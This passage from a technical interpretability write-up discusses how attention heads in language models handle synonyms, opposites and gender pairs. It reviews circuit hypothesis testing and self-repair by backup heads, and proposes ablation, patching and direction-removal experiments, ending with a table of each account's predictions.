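In a larger model, a lack of overlap between the most important heads is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism, because more heads can do the same work. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for a task about names with the ten for a task about colours. The tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, but half of the ten heads that GPT-2 XL used for names behaved the same way on colours.

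### Testing whether the heads matter

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into statistical tests. One of them asks whether removing a circuit $C^*$ does more damage than removing a random circuit $C^r$ of the same size. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: P(\text{removing } C^* \text{ does more damage than removing } C^r) \le q^*$$

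The test used a $q^*$ of 0.9, 100 random circuits, and a significance level of 5%. With these settings, the circuit has to do more damage than at least 96 of the 100 random ones.

They applied the test to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. All four passed when the random circuits used for comparison excluded the circuit's own connections, but one failed when the random circuits could include them. The result of counting heads also depends on the choice of random comparison.

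Stricter tests required a circuit to perform as well as the full model, to contain all the relevant information, and to have no unnecessary connections. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about half the connections from one of the circuits without making it a worse match for the full model.

The damage test was also flawed. With one ablation method, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing everything. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality, particularly with that method. An experiment on word relations should therefore use at least two kinds of ablation.

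### Backup heads can hide a dependence

Removing a head may do little damage because other components take over its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers had backups, although these didn't replace the missing head completely. The amount of repair is

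$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to the score of the right answer, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in that score after the rest of the model has responded. Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to the score of "large", but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5. Then $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −2 and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is −0.5, so later components have made up 1.5 points.

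Backups can also make a shared head look specialised. Suppose one head helps with both synonyms and opposites, but only synonyms have a backup that takes over when the head is ablated. Ablating the head will then hurt the model's performance on opposites and barely affect synonyms, as we would expect if separate heads handled the two relations.

Researchers can reduce this risk by holding later components at their normal outputs while they ablate the head. This measures the head's direct effect on the answer, but it misses effects through later components, such as when the head passes "small" to an MLP. Ablating likely backups together with the head covers some of those cases. The results from these methods should agree before researchers conclude that a relation doesn't need the head.

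### An experiment that could separate the four accounts

A decisive experiment would test all three relations and the controls in one model.

Every test word should be a single token, and the synonym, opposite and gender lists should have similar word frequencies. The synonym and opposite lists should start from the same words, so that "small" is paired with "little" in one and "large" in the other. Any acceptable synonym should count as correct. The opposites should be gradable, and some, such as "early" and "late", should have no obvious link to gender.

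The model should complete each pair in both directions, so that a single fixed offset isn't enough for gender pairs. Researchers would find the heads using half the pairs and test them on the rest, keeping both directions of a pair in the same half. The Google test set has only 23 gender pairs, which limits the test. Repeating the split many times would show how much the results depend on particular words, but it wouldn't make up for having so few pairs.

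Prompts should present each relation in several formats, such as a direct request, a question and a list of examples. Requests for gender pairs should ask for the counterpart of the other gender without naming that gender, to match the requests for opposites.

**Ablation.** Let $L_r(H)$ be the damage to relation $r$ from ablating a set of heads $H$. With $H_O$ as the top heads for opposites and $H_S$ as those for synonyms, a double dissociation requires

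$$L_O(H_O) > L_S(H_O) \quad\text{and}\quad L_S(H_S) > L_O(H_S)$$

Both conditions are necessary. If ablating $H_O$ lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on opposites and 10 on synonyms, the heads look specialised. But if ablating $H_S$ lowers accuracy by 25 points on opposites and 12 on synonyms, opposites are simply easier to disrupt. The same comparison should cover gender pairs and the controls, with random heads from the same layers as a baseline.

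Even a double dissociation could come from heads that carry the words "opposite" and "synonym" to the end of the prompt. To separate those heads from heads that carry the word "small", researchers could block a head's attention to one word at a time. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they blocked attention to a question about colours in the heads that read it. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

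Researchers could use patching to take what the heads read from "cold" in "A synonym of cold is" and insert it into "The opposite of small is". If the heads carry a word's meaning for both relations, the answer should change from "large" to "hot". Similarly, moving what they read from "king" in a gender prompt into a synonym prompt should produce an answer like "ruler" or "monarch".

The next test is to keep the word, such as "small", and patch the relation. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features is already known to change the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the test would need to show whether the same heads read "small" before and after the swap. Patching the signal for opposites into a gender prompt is less useful because many people regard "queen" as the opposite of "king", so the answer might stay the same under any of the four accounts.

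**Transferring a direction.** The last step tests the shared-reversal account directly. Researchers would find the direction $\hat{v}$ that separates "large" from "small" inside a head, after the $W_V$ matrix, and remove it from what the head writes:

$$W_O W_V \;\rightarrow\; W_O\,(I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^\top)\,W_V$$

The head might combine size and gender, as the answer-selection head seems to combine different kinds of relevant content, so the researchers would make their changes inside the head. If the model can then no longer turn "small" into "large", they would test the altered head on "cold" and "hot", then on "king" and "queen".

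If "cold" still leads to "hot" after the removal, the head has no general direction even for opposites, so there is no reason to expect one that also covers gender. If all three pairs fail while synonyms and country-capital pairs still work, the head probably uses one direction for both opposites and gender pairs. Removing random directions should have little effect. Removing a direction learned from half the gender pairs should disrupt the other half. Otherwise, the method may be too weak to detect a shared direction.

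The table gives each account's predictions.

| Step | Relatedness | Separate heads | Shared reversal | Shared route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the lists of top heads | Synonyms, opposites and other related words share heads | Little overlap beyond that with unrelated tasks | Opposites and gender pairs share heads that synonyms lack | All three relations share the heads that read the word |
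| Ablate the top heads for opposites | Synonyms and other related words suffer too | Only opposites suffer | Opposites and gender pairs suffer | All three suffer if the heads read "small", but only opposites if they read "opposite" |
| Patch "cold" from a synonym prompt into an opposite prompt | "Hot", "cold" and "chilly" all become more likely | Synonyms of "cold" become more likely, or little changes | Little changes, because the reversing heads play no part in synonyms | The answer becomes "hot" |
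| Change the relation signal from opposite to synonym | The heads promote the same mixture of words | Different heads now read "small" | The reversing heads stop contributing | The same heads read "small", and the answer becomes "little" |
| Remove the direction for "large" and "small", then test "king" | "Queen" survives | "Queen" survives | "Queen" is lost | "Queen" survives |

Different accounts may be right about different heads in the same model. For example, the same heads could read "small" for every relation, while separate heads write "little" and "large". Researchers should therefore compare the results with the table separately for heads that read the word, heads that read the relation and heads that write the answer.
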